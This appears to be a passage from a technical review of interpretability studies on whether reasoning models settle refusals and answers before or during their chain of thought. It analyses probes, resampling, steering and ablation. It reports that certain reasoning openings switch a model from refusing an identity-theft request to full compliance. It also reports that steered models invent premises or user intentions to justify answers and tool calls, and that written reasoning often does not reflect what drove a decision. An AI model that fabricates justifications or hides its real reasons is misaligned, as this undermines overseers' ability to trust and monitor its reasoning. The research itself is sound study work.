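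For the resampling test, Ri and colleagues sampled eight pieces of reasoning per prompt, cut each one at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length, and sampled eight final responses from each cut. The average continuation variance was already below 0.2 at the 20% cut in all four models, and it fell further at later cuts. They conclude that the reasoning mostly continues along a path set near its start.

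This conclusion has two problems. The researchers compare the variance with that of a coin flip but don't report it for complete runs from the prompt alone, so the result doesn't show how much the first 20% of the reasoning contributed. In the main description, they write only that they sampled final responses from each cut, but they may have forced the model to answer there, as they did in a companion experiment. If so, low variance at 20% shows that the model leans consistently one way at that point. It could lean just as consistently the other way by the end, with variance near zero at both cuts. Some outcomes do seem to change, because most models in the companion experiment complied more often as the reasoning got longer.

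The researchers also compared each model's responses with and without reasoning, using 32 of each per prompt. Depending on the model and the kind of prompt, between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both, and the other three models tended to comply more with both. This is good evidence that reasoning did not make these models better at telling the two apart. But reasoning changed the majority outcome for up to 30% of prompts, which is a large share if the reasoning text is supposed to have little influence.

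### Sentences that seem to deliberate

A model often writes as though it is weighing whether to refuse. Ri and colleagues tested whether such passages affect the outcome. They sampled four reasoning traces for each of 500 prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless. Three other language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of the traces switched from one side to the other at least once.

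For each swing, the researchers cut the reasoning just before and just after it and sampled 100 final responses from each cut. They called the outcome "locked" if at least 95% of the responses from the earlier cut agreed. They called the swing "meaningful" if it changed the refusal rate by a statistically significant amount, and "performative" otherwise.

Between 71% and 92% of swings were performative, depending on the model, and roughly three-quarters occurred when the outcome was already locked. Deliberation in the text is therefore usually a poor sign that the outcome is changing. When a swing did have a significant effect, it moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested 87% to 98% of the time.

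"Performative" is a strong word for a result that isn't statistically significant. With 100 responses on each side, a change from 50% to 60% would usually go undetected. The labels are also imperfect, since all three labelling models agreed on only 64% of sentences. The small sample doesn't affect the finding that most swings occur after the outcome has locked, but some of those swings may be labelling errors.

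### The missing baseline on the prompt

Ri and colleagues compared their probe with a text classifier that was given only the first word of the reasoning. The classifier's AUROC over all prompts was between 0.50 and 0.60. In Olmo-3-7B-Think it was 0.500 with no variation between resamples, as would be expected if the model always began with the same word. This control shows that the first word alone doesn't explain the probe's performance. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes a classifier given the prompt, so the results don't show whether the probe would outperform one.

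The refusal rates in the appendix suggest that a prompt baseline would do better than the first word. GPT-OSS-20B refused 58% of the harmless prompts from one collection, 43% from a second and 3% from a third. A classifier using only a prompt's collection would have an AUROC of about 0.67. That is well below the probe's AUROC, but a classifier that used the prompts' wording would probably do better than this crude one.

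The probe's high AUROC and the low continuation variance also aren't independent evidence. Every run of a prompt has the same activation at the prompt's last token, so a probe there can only estimate the prompt's refusal rate, not which runs will refuse. The same is true at the first token of the reasoning if every run starts with the same word. Such a probe can reach a high AUROC only if most prompts lead fairly consistently to one outcome.

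Suppose half the prompts lead to refusal in 95% of runs and the other half in 5%. The best possible AUROC is then 0.95, the top of the range that Ri and colleagues found. The expected variance among eight complete runs from the prompt alone is 7/8 × 4 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.17, which is below 0.2 before the model has written any reasoning. With rates of 84% and 16%, the best AUROC is 0.84 and the variance is about 0.47, so the early reasoning would have to settle some outcomes to bring the variance below 0.2. Real prompts don't fall into two such groups, but the calculation shows that both results could arise mainly because the prompt largely fixes the outcome.

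This does not show how the prompt affects refusal. The AUROC and the variance would be the same whether the probe reads the judgement that produces the refusal, an unused copy of that judgement, or a feature of the request that correlates with refusal.

Two other results from Ri and colleagues suggest that the readability of the signal and the influence of the reasoning don't always change together. They measured the distance between the average activations for refusal and compliance at each point in the reasoning, relative to the spread within each group. This separation was high at the first token, fell through the middle and rose again at the end, whereas continuation variance only fell. Refusal and compliance were therefore harder to distinguish in the middle than at the start, even though the outcome was more settled. One likely reason is that activations in the middle also reflect whatever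 sentence the model is writing, which increases the spread.

The other result comes from safety training. Training on reasoning written by other models lowered the first-token probe's AUROC by 0.11 on average but left the number of meaningful swings largely unchanged. Training on the model's own reasoning reduced the number of meaningful swings but preserved the probe's accuracy. These results show that the strength of the early signal is a poor guide to how much the reasoning matters. They don't show that the signal has no effect, because training changes many things at once.

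### Finding the step where an answer settles

Cutting the reasoning after every sentence can show which one settles an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* does this with forced answers for three models on maths, logic and science problems. After each sentence, the researchers end the reasoning, add a phrase like "Therefore, the final answer is", and take the model's most likely answer. If pᵢ is the model's confidence after sentence i, the contribution of that sentence is

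Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest Δ. In GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to one set of maths problems, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so the answer usually settled abruptly.

The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Models often checked or questioned the answer after the boundary, and sentences beginning with words like "wait" were about as common after it as before. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) also found that the text doesn't reliably show when a model commits to an answer. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, their internal measure of commitment agreed with when the answer appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps.

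GPT-OSS-20B is also one of the models in which refusals looked settled by 20% of the reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* uses a different kind of problem, but its selection of cases also matters. It excluded every case where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and every case where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5, so an answer fixed by the prompt alone could hardly appear in the results. The same filter might explain why difficulty mattered less than it did for Boppana and colleagues, who kept the questions that models can answer from recall.

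The paper also defines confidence in two ways. The main text uses the probability of the most likely first token of any answer, while an appendix uses the probability of the first token of the *final* answer. Under the first definition, the largest jump could be towards an answer that the model later abandons. GPT-OSS-20B did form such answers before the boundary, often favouring a wrong candidate with an average probability of about 0.69 and then revising it. Someone who saw only that step could not tell whether the answer was temporary or settled, because the researchers label each answer by comparing it with the model's eventual answer.

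To test whether the reasoning after the boundary matters, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to competition problems by up to five and made the model answer again:

| Numbers changed | Same answer after changes before the boundary | Same answer after changes beyond it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier reasoning clearly matters more, although the comparison isn't quite even. When the researchers changed numbers after the boundary, the model could still read the intact reasoning before it, but when they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no correct later statement to rely on. The later reasoning also affects the answer, since changing half of its numbers altered 28% of the answers. The paper cautions that the added phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer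 it might otherwise have reconsidered.

The researchers then trained a probe to tell from the activations whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. This differs from the probes discussed so far, because it predicts whether the answer is settled, not what it is. They trained it on maths problems and had it signal when it predicted a final answer twice in a row. On new problems from the same collection, it did as follows:

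| Model | Signalled too early | Signalled exactly at the boundary | Never signalled | Median delay, as a share of the reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 6% | 27% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 16% | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2% | 4% | 0% | 19% |

For GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B, the probe was good at detecting that the boundary had passed but poor at locating it. It also worked on other kinds of problems, though for Qwen3-14B it signalled too early on up to 21% of them. Stopping the model at the probe's signal preserved more accuracy than stopping at a fixed percentage of the reasoning. A classifier given the recent sentences might detect a finished calculation just as well, but the comparison did not include one.

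### When the opening sentence decides

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) made the comparison with the prompt alone that Ri and colleagues did not make. They gave four models 1,946 harmful or borderline requests. For each request, they sampled five complete pieces of reasoning, then five responses from each piece. An automatic grader scored every response from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). They then compared the spread of all 25 scores with the average spread among the five responses that shared the same reasoning.

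Fixing the reasoning reduced the spread in all four models, and in GPT-OSS-20B the average standard deviation fell to 0.003. Some reduction would occur even if the reasoning had no effect. For example, if one response out of 25 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the overall standard deviation is about 0.20, but the average within five groups of five is 0.08.

The better evidence comes from prompts where the overall standard deviation was at least 0.43 and the average standard deviation within groups was at most 0.03. If every score is 0 or 1, the outcomes for these prompts were well mixed, but each piece of reasoning led to the same outcome every time. If responses were independent coin flips, all five groups would be unanimous about once in a million prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found at least 32 such prompts in each of the two models they examined further. For these prompts, whether the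 model refuses depends on which reasoning it happens to write.

For these prompts, they then looked for the point where the outcome settles. They cut the reasoning after each sentence and sampled ten free continuations, so the model could still reach a different outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, the spread of outcomes shrank gradually as the reasoning went on. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it often collapsed after the first sentence.

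To test the first sentence directly, the researchers started the model's reasoning with different openings and sampled 15 continuations from each. These are the average compliance scores for a request to explain identity theft. The last column is for a second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, given the same openings:

| How the reasoning opens | Llama-8B | Qwen-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model is trying to figure out how someone might do it | 0.98 | 1.00 |
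| Someone is asking the model how to do it | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| The model has come across a "really concerning question" | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| The model is trying to figure out how to educate someone about it | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The request is the same in every row, so the prompt alone can't explain the differences. The first two openings describe nearly the same situation, but one presents the topic as the model's own puzzle and the other as a request from someone else. Both models learned from the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers suggest that both models picked up the same associations from it.

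These results are compatible with low variance after the first 20% of the reasoning, since the opening sentence usually falls within that portion. An outcome can settle very early and still depend on the reasoning. The results don't show how often this happens, because the researchers selected prompts with mixed outcomes. On many other prompts, particularly with Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, every response was a refusal.

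Even complete agreement across runs doesn't prove that the model decided before it began to reason because, as Yamaguchi and colleagues point out, it could reach the same decision during the reasoning every time. A calculator, for example, has to add the numbers on every run, even though the sum is always the same.

### Answers computed during the reasoning

Arithmetic is a clear example. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". After seeing three worked examples of how to write out the steps, the models solved nearly every problem. The answer is the same on every run, so resampling whole solutions would make it look settled from the start.

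The researchers trained separate linear probes at each token and layer to predict the values of A and B. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing, with no calculation appearing in both. These are the ranges across the nine models for the best probe before and during the reasoning:

| Value | Steps needed | Best accuracy before the reasoning | Best accuracy during it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
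| B | 1 | 29% to 67% | 95% to 100% |
| A, the final answer | 2 | 18% to 26% | 93% to 100% |

Probes on five models scored exactly 17.8% for A before the reasoning, which suggests that they did no better than always guessing the most common digit. Accuracy rose only a few tokens before the model wrote each value, so the late probes may partly be detecting the value the model is about to write. When the task included a third variable that the answer didn't require, no probe in Qwen2.5-7B reached 44% accuracy for that variable.

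A linear probe could miss an answer stored in another form, so Kudo and colleagues also used activation patching. They ran the model on a second problem and copied its activations for one equation, four layers at a time, into the run on the first problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, patching the written reasoning often changed the final answer to the second problem's answer, while patching the original problem statement had little effect.

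The researchers kept the reasoning text fixed while they patched, so changing an activation in the problem statement couldn't change the answer by changing what the model wrote. The experiment shows that the model takes the answer mainly from its reasoning and not directly from the problem, but it doesn't test whether the problem determines the reasoning. The problems are also artificial, so a model can't recall their answers as it might for an exam question. Refusals may be closer to recall, since a model can often recognise a forbidden request without working anything out.

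### Why resampling cannot identify the signal

Resampling estimates the probability of each outcome given a piece of text. Comparing these probabilities for two pieces of text, such as the same prompt with two different opening sentences, is a causal test of whether the difference between them changes the outcome. When the model wrote both openings itself, this test is milder than Cox and colleagues' planted arguments. But changing a sentence changes the activations at every layer and every later position, so any signal that a probe reads changes along with everything else.

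In the two-number model, matching a probe to the moment of commitment doesn't show whether the number it reads drives the answer. Suppose the opening sentence sets e to 1 or −1 with equal probability, s again copies e, and the answer depends only on e. Before the opening sentence, half the continuations end in "yes", so the variance, 4q(1 − q), is 1. After it, all the continuations agree and the variance is 0. Probes on e and s both go from chance to perfect accuracy at that sentence.

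More continuations would not separate e from s, because the two agree in every one. To separate them, the researcher would have to set s to −1 while leaving e at 1, and they can't do that by changing where they cut the text.

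## Steering: pushing the model along the direction the probe found

To change s without changing e, a researcher has to intervene on the activations themselves. Steering is the simplest way to do this. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation:

x′ = x + αw

Here x is the activation at a chosen layer and token, w is the direction, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If w points from "no" to "yes", a positive α should make "yes" more likely and a negative α less likely. Studies usually report the flip rate, the share of answers that change.

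The researcher has to choose the layer, the tokens, the strength and the direction, and any of these choices can determine the result. Many researchers steer at the layer where the probe is most accurate, but Gilg and colleagues' preference steering worked best nine layers earlier. Researchers can steer only at the last token of the prompt, or at every token the model writes, including the answer. The direction can be the probe's weights, the difference of means, or a vector trained to produce the outcome. Papers also scale their directions differently, so a steering strength of α = 10 can be weak in one paper and strong in another.

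### Pushes beyond the natural range

If w is a difference of means at its original length, α has a natural unit, because α = −1 moves the average "yes" activation to the average "no" activation. A stronger push moves activations further than the distance between the two averages.

Suppose a model's log-odds of answering "yes" (the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by that of "no") are 3 in a typical "yes" run and −3 in a typical "no" run. The signal along w might account for all of this difference of 6, or for only 0.5 of it, with other parts of the activation supplying the rest. If the log-odds change in proportion to the push, the probability of "yes" in a typical "yes" run becomes:

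| Push | If the signal accounts for all of the difference | If it accounts for a twelfth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 95% |
| α = −1 | 5% | 92% |
| α = −8 | Almost 0% | 27% |
| α = −12 | Almost 0% | 5% |

The answer flips in both cases at α = −12. A flip at that strength shows that the direction can move the outcome, but not that the model normally relies on it much. Steering at α = −1 would distinguish the two cases.

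Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token the model wrote, using strengths from 2 to 20, so their weakest push was twice the distance between the two averages. They measured that distance at the last token of the prompt, and it may be larger later in the response, so these multiples are only a rough guide. Even so, they did not test a strength of 1, which would best imitate the natural difference.

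### Early answers on four yes-or-no tasks

The study tested five models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. They judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sports was plausible, and whether a conclusion followed from clues about the order of three objects. Each prompt included four worked examples with reasoning. The model chose between options (A) and (B), whose order varied at random, and the probe had to predict the meaning of the answer, not its letter.

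Before steering, Cox and colleagues tested how much each answer depended on the written reasoning. They took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and had the model answer again. In a second test, GPT-5 made small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. These are the ranges across the five models:

| Task | Probe AUROC before the reasoning | Answers changed after removal | Answers changed after substitution |
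| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sports | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |

The probes were much weaker on logical deduction. Cox and colleagues suggest that the models work out those answers while reasoning, since reasoning helps most on this task. That explanation fits the differences between tasks but not those between models. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points of accuracy from reasoning and had the best probe, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the worst.

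The removal test shows whether a model keeps its answer without the reasoning. The paper treats a kept answer as direct evidence that the model formed it before the reasoning, but the model may have computed it only when asked to answer. On logical deduction, at least 80% of answers stayed the same without the reasoning, even though the linear probes read them poorly beforehand. Either the probes missed an answer that was already there, or the models worked it out when asked to answer.

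For the steering test, Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed the model towards the wrong answer at the layer with the best probe. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to the probe's. The probe direction flipped more answers than the random one in every combination of model and task. The gap was widest in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, because random pushes had less effect on these larger models. The probe directions worked about equally well in all five models.

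### Why the random control levels off near 50%

Random pushes flipped many answers too, and as they got stronger their flip rate generally settled at about 50%. A sufficiently large disturbance stops the model from doing the task, so it starts to guess. Suppose it guesses "yes" with probability g. It then flips a share 1 − g of the answers that used to be "yes" and a share g of those that used to be "no". If there are equal numbers of each, the flip rate is

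½(1 − g) + ½g = ½

This holds for any g, so a damaged model that always writes "no" also has a flip rate of 50%, but it flips 100% of the former "yes" answers. A study that only pushed "yes" answers towards "no" could therefore get a 100% flip rate from damage alone and beat a mixed control at 50%. Cox and colleagues pushed in both directions and beat the control in both, which a damaged model with a fixed preference for one answer couldn't do.

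The control also used 50 random questions, including some the model had answered incorrectly, whereas the main test used only questions it had answered correctly. Wrong answers are probably less stable, so this difference is more likely to have raised the control's flip rate than to have made the probe direction look more effective than it is.

The flip rates also leave out responses with no readable answer, which became common at high steering strengths. Cox and colleagues dropped any setting with fewer than 20 readable responses.

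A larger problem is that a random direction is a weak control, as the two-number model showed. If steering along the probe direction has a larger effect than steering along a random one, the probe direction affects something the model uses, but that could be the topic or the general tone of the text.

A stronger control pushes along the direction of another feature that a probe can decode from the same activations but that has no bearing on the answer. For the sports task, this direction could be the difference of means between sentences about football and sentences about basketball, provided that each sport has equal numbers of plausible and implausible sentences. If a push of the same length along this direction flips as many answers, disturbing almost any meaningful feature would flip them. If it flips few, the effect of the original direction is more specific to the answer. The researcher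 should also report how many responses each push makes unreadable, because a push that leaves more responses readable has more chances to show a flip.

### Acting on the reasoning or on the answer

When steering succeeded, the model's reasoning sometimes changed to fit the new answer. In one example, the model correctly answered a sports question about Lionel Messi, but when steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer. In another case, Gemma 2 2B contradicted its own reasoning by repeating the clue that limes were the cheapest fruit and then rejecting the statement that they were.

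Cox and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5-mini, check each flipped response for false premises and judge whether the conclusion followed from what the model had written. This gives four categories:

| | Conclusion follows | Conclusion doesn't follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All premises true | Sound reasoning | Non-entailment |
| Some premise false | Confabulation | Hallucination |

They argue that steering did not merely break the model, because the steered model sometimes invented a premise to support its new answer (confabulation), which takes some ability to reason. They also argue that steering doesn't work only by changing the reasoning, because the answer sometimes changed while the reasoning still supported the old one (non-entailment).

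Most flipped responses were not confabulations, which weakens the argument from confabulation. Cox and colleagues checked the judge's consistency by rerunning 200 of its classifications, chosen at random, and it gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. In the original run, 108 of the 200 were hallucinations, meaning that their reasoning was both false and illogical, as one would expect from a damaged model. Another 47 were confabulations, 40 were cases of non-entailment, and 5 were sound. The share of hallucinations rose with the strength of the push, so responses to weaker pushes are better evidence of a targeted effect.

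Neither confabulation nor non-entailment shows that the early signal produces the answer. The push continues throughout the response, so it can add a false premise to the reasoning, and the model can then reach the new answer from that premise. Confabulation is therefore expected if steering acts on the reasoning. The push can also change the choice at the tokens where the model states its answer without changing the reasoning, which would produce non-entailment.

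The random order of the options rules out the simplest version of this second route, in which steering just favours a letter such as A. That would help the intended answer on half the questions and hurt it on the rest. The steering must act on something closer to the meaning of "plausible" or "acceptable", which the model then matches to a letter. However, this matching could still happen at the very end of the response.

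Cox and colleagues make a related argument by running the direction through the model's output layer to see which words it favours. They report words for general concepts, such as "impossible" on the anachronism task, rather than labels such as "yes" or "no". But for Gemma 2 2B, the top words on that task include "severe", "heavy" and "fortawesome", so the method doesn't always give a clear meaning.

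The experiment also does not change the activation that made the early prediction possible. The probe reads that activation at the colon before the reasoning, but the push starts only after that token. The experiment therefore tests the direction at later tokens, where the model might use it for a different purpose.

Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether steering changes the answer directly or by changing the reasoning. Telling these apart would require switching off the push before the model states its answer, which they leave to future work. They conclude that the direction is available before the reasoning, carries meaning and can causally affect the answer, and they take no position on whether steering alters an early commitment. The evidence supports that conclusion, though it shows the causal effect only for pushes much larger than the natural difference.

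### Steering models that were trained to reason

All five models could write out reasoning when prompted, but none had the extensive training in reasoning that newer models receive. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, which had such training, steering had a negligible effect compared with random pushes. The probe was also weaker than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC exceeded 0.9.

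They suggest that GPT-OSS-20B works out most answers during its reasoning. For anachronisms, they speculate that the answer is readable early but the model depends more on its written reasoning. However, the push had little effect even though it covered the answer tokens. Han and colleagues called their own steering experiment uninterpretable after a similar failure, and this result deserves the same caution. The architecture may be part of the problem, since GPT-OSS-20B sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) left the model out of their steering experiments in *Therefore I am. I Think* because they thought this design needed a different technique.

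They did manage to steer two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The outcome was whether the model would call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a weather service. The questions came from two benchmarks, When2Call and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), and only some could be answered with the tools provided. A probe at the last token before the reasoning predicted the model's decision with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks.

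The steering direction was the difference of means at that token. Esakkiraja and colleagues applied it while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its response, with strengths of 4, 8 and 12, or 10, 20 and 30 for GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL. They tested 100 new questions in each direction. These are the flip rates at the highest strength:

| Model and benchmark | Reasoning | Pushed away from a tool call | Pushed towards a tool call |
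| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | On | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | On | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | On | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | On | 58% | 79% |

In most rows the flip rate rose steadily with steering strength, as expected if the direction affects the decision. The exception is GLM-Z1-9B on When2Call. When pushed away from a tool call, it changed its decision in 9% to 11% of cases at all three strengths.

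This study includes the stronger kind of control. The researchers steered generation with a true-versus-false direction taken from an unrelated set of logic problems. This flipped no decisions in either model on either benchmark. Disturbance is therefore unlikely to explain the flips in the table, and simply rerunning the model would probably have changed few decisions. The researchers describe this control only in a footnote, where they report that the two settings had similar activation norms. Similar norms do not guarantee pushes of equal length, so the comparison may be slightly uneven.

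The push had a larger effect on Qwen3-4B when the model could reason. If the model had decided before reasoning and the reasoning only justified the decision, one might expect similar flip rates with reasoning on and off. The difference suggests that some of the effect passes through the reasoning, although the researchers also pushed at many more tokens when the model wrote out its reasoning.

Steering often made the reasoning longer. Esakkiraja and colleagues divided the questions into 16 groups by model, benchmark, direction of the push and whether the decision flipped. In 11 groups, the average length of the reasoning grew by at least a third. The largest relative increase, from 208 to 477 tokens, was on When2Call questions where Qwen3-4B kept its tool call despite the push. The researchers interpret the extra text as the model trying to resist the push or justify it. They report only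 the flip rate for the unrelated direction, so other disturbances may also lengthen the reasoning.

Before steering, decisions that later flipped had longer reasoning than decisions that held, for both models, both benchmarks and both directions. For example, when Qwen3-4B was about to call a tool on When2Call, its original reasoning averaged 537 tokens for decisions that later flipped and 208 for those that didn't. The flips may therefore come mostly from close decisions. If so, a flip rate of 50% depends as much on how many close decisions the test contains as on how strongly the model relies on the direction.

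When steering did produce a tool call, the model often invented a reason for it. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only tool available could set the volume. Qwen3-4B originally replied that it couldn't play music. Under steering, it called the tool to set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared each steered response with the original and assigned it to one of six categories. On When2Call, they agreed on the category for 58 of the cases where Qwen3-4B switched to a tool call, and they labelled 53 of these as relying on invented facts, settings or user intentions.

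Esakkiraja and colleagues take this as evidence that the reasoning rationalises a decision already made. But as with the confabulations, the push was active while the model wrote its reasoning, so it could have produced the invented facts directly, and those facts could then have led to the tool call. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the decision or the justification came first. The reasoning is still a poor guide to why the model's decision changed, since it never mentions the push.

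### Equal accuracy, unequal effect

The choice of probe can matter as much as the choice of control. Kazei trained two probes on Qwen3-1.7B to predict whether it would refuse a factual question or invent an answer. The probes differed only in whether they read the final layer's activation before or after the model rescales it, just before the output layer.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy | First words flipped to a refusal opening |
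| --- | --- | --- |
| Activation before rescaling | 88.9% | 41% |
| Activation after rescaling | 89.4% | 92% |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but one direction has more than twice the effect of the other. The cosine between the directions is 0.49 (1 would mean that they point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). Kazei applied both pushes before the rescaling, to the same kind of activation that the weaker direction was trained on. A researcher who had tried only the weaker direction would have concluded that the signal had a moderate effect, and the probe's accuracy would not have shown that another direction had a larger one.

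Kazei's method avoids the problem of steering throughout the response. He pushed once, at the last token of the prompt, and then left the model alone. He also measured each push relative to the length of the activation itself, which makes strengths easier to compare. The test used 30 questions that the model had originally answered incorrectly:

| Push, relative to the activation's length | Response opens like a refusal | Response is a refusal |
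| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

Typical refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the push reliably made the model start with "As". But in about 70% of cases the model went on to answer the question. For example, it wrote "As of 2024" and then named the wrong film director. A study that counted only first words would have reported almost complete control over refusal.

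Kazei tested whether the push did more than choose the first word by forcing the response to begin with "As" without changing the activations. The model then refused 11 of the 30 questions, compared with 9 under the push and 8 when the forced word was "No". With so few questions the rates could still differ somewhat, but there is no sign that the push did more than select an opening. This supports the concern about steering at the answer tokens. At the last token of the final layer, only the rescaling and the output layer remain, so a push there changes little except the choice of the next word.

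Pushing the other way had a larger effect on the outcome. On 30 questions that the model had refused, a push of 0.3 cut the number of refusals to 12, and most of the new responses contained invented answers. At the same strength, three random directions and a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels each left at least 29 of the 30 refusals in place. The shuffled-label direction is a useful addition to the random ones because it comes from the same activations and training procedure as the probe's direction. When Kazei raised the strength to 1.2, however, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers.

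He then compared three ways of deriving the direction. One was the probe trained on the rescaled activations. Another was a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, chosen because it was active in refusals and favoured words like "as". The last was a vector trained directly to make refusal openings more likely. These are the shares of 201 wrong answers whose first word became a refusal opening:

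| Direction | Push of 0.12 | Push of 0.30 | Push of 0.91 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | 22% | 35% | 92% |
| Single feature | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Trained to produce the opening | 54% | 100% | 100% |

The single feature predicts less well than a probe (AUROC 0.895 against 0.944), but it needs a much smaller push to steer the model. Sadeghi and Becker likewise found that the best directions for predicting were not the best for steering. The difference here probably arises because the probe draws on anything that distinguishes refusals from invented answers, including signs of a formal or apologetic tone. Another feature, active in 97% of refusals, favoured words like "sorry", but pushing along it never made the model begin with an apology.

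At a strength of 0.91, all three directions look almost equally effective. The difference between them is visible only at lower strengths, so a study should report the effect at every strength tested, not just the one that worked best.

### Pushing towards correct answers

The model can always open with a refusal, but no single push can supply the correct answer to every question. When Kazei steered the same model along a direction that predicted correct answers, 17% of wrong answers became correct at the highest strength. The same share became correct when he pushed just as hard in the opposite direction. The improvements came from a small group of questions where the model was already close to the right answer, so almost any disturbance could make its answer correct.

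Reversing the sign of the push is an easy check, and it also exposed a problem in his refusal test on Llama 3.2 3B. A strong push towards refusal turned 75% of 12 wrong answers into refusals, but an equally strong push away from refusal turned 83% of them into refusals. Both pushes were about eight times the length of the activation vector.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) searched much more widely for a direction that improves answers. They trained a small 3-million-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle where the goal is to combine six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each calculation and can return to an earlier position when an attempt fails. The puzzle is simple enough for a program to check at every step whether the target is still reachable. The model solved about 71% of new puzzles.

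They took directions from correctness probes and from the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect solutions. They also optimised a vector directly to reduce the model's loss on a correct final answer as much as possible when added to the activation.

The probe and the difference of means depend only on how activations vary with the outcome. Only direct optimisation takes into account how the push affects the rest of the model. If it had succeeded where the other methods failed, their failure would have been due to how they derived the direction.

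Early in the solution, the probes predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be correct, and their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end. But none of the steering directions reliably improved the answers. In the main comparison on 256 puzzles, steering attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) corrected at most 5 wrong answers. The difference of means corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones, while direct optimisation corrected 5 and spoiled 3. A probe direction applied to all 22 heads corrected 3 and spoiled 7.

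About 74 of the 256 answers would have been wrong to begin with, so there were many to correct. The net gain from direct optimisation was 2 answers, or 0.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1 points. A small benefit is possible, but one of more than about 3 points is unlikely.

Nwadike and colleagues also varied the component, the token, the strength and the sign of the push, but found no setting that helped consistently. Steering the heads where correct and incorrect solutions differed most worked no better than steering heads chosen at random. Steering at several points in each solution changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. The pushes did change the length of the solutions and how often the model went back to an earlier position.

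Direct optimisation is an incomplete test. The researchers trained each vector to make a correct answer more likely after reasoning the model had already written, but tested it on new solutions, where steering could also change the reasoning. A vector that helps the model write the right expression at the end of an existing solution may not help it choose the next calculation.

Steering's failure to improve answers also doesn't rule out that the model uses its signal of correctness. A signal that the current attempt has failed doesn't specify which numbers to combine instead, but it could make the model backtrack. Jiang and colleagues found such an effect in Qwen3-8B, where pushing along a direction for being on course to succeed made the model less likely to backtrack. In the puzzle model, steering changed how often the model backtracked but didn't consistently increase or decrease it, which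 is weak evidence that the signal doesn't have this role.

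## Removing or swapping the signal

Pushing a model's activations along a direction can flip its answer even if the model barely relies on that direction in normal runs. To test whether the model needs the signal, researchers ablate (delete) it and check whether the outcome changes. If an internal harm signal causes a model to refuse to explain how to forge a prescription, the model should refuse less often without that signal.

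### Ways of deleting a direction

To delete a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

x′ = x − (v · x)v

Here v is the direction scaled to length 1, and v · x is the activation's score along it. After the subtraction, every prompt has a score of zero.

In the two-number model, deleting s from the state (1, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the answer is still "yes". A researcher who had extracted the difference of means would instead delete the direction (1, 1), which is (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. The state's score along that direction is 1.41, so subtracting that component leaves (0, 0). The model can no longer answer, because the deletion removed e along with s. Ablation therefore has the same weakness as steering when a direction mixes numbers the model uses with numbers it doesn't.

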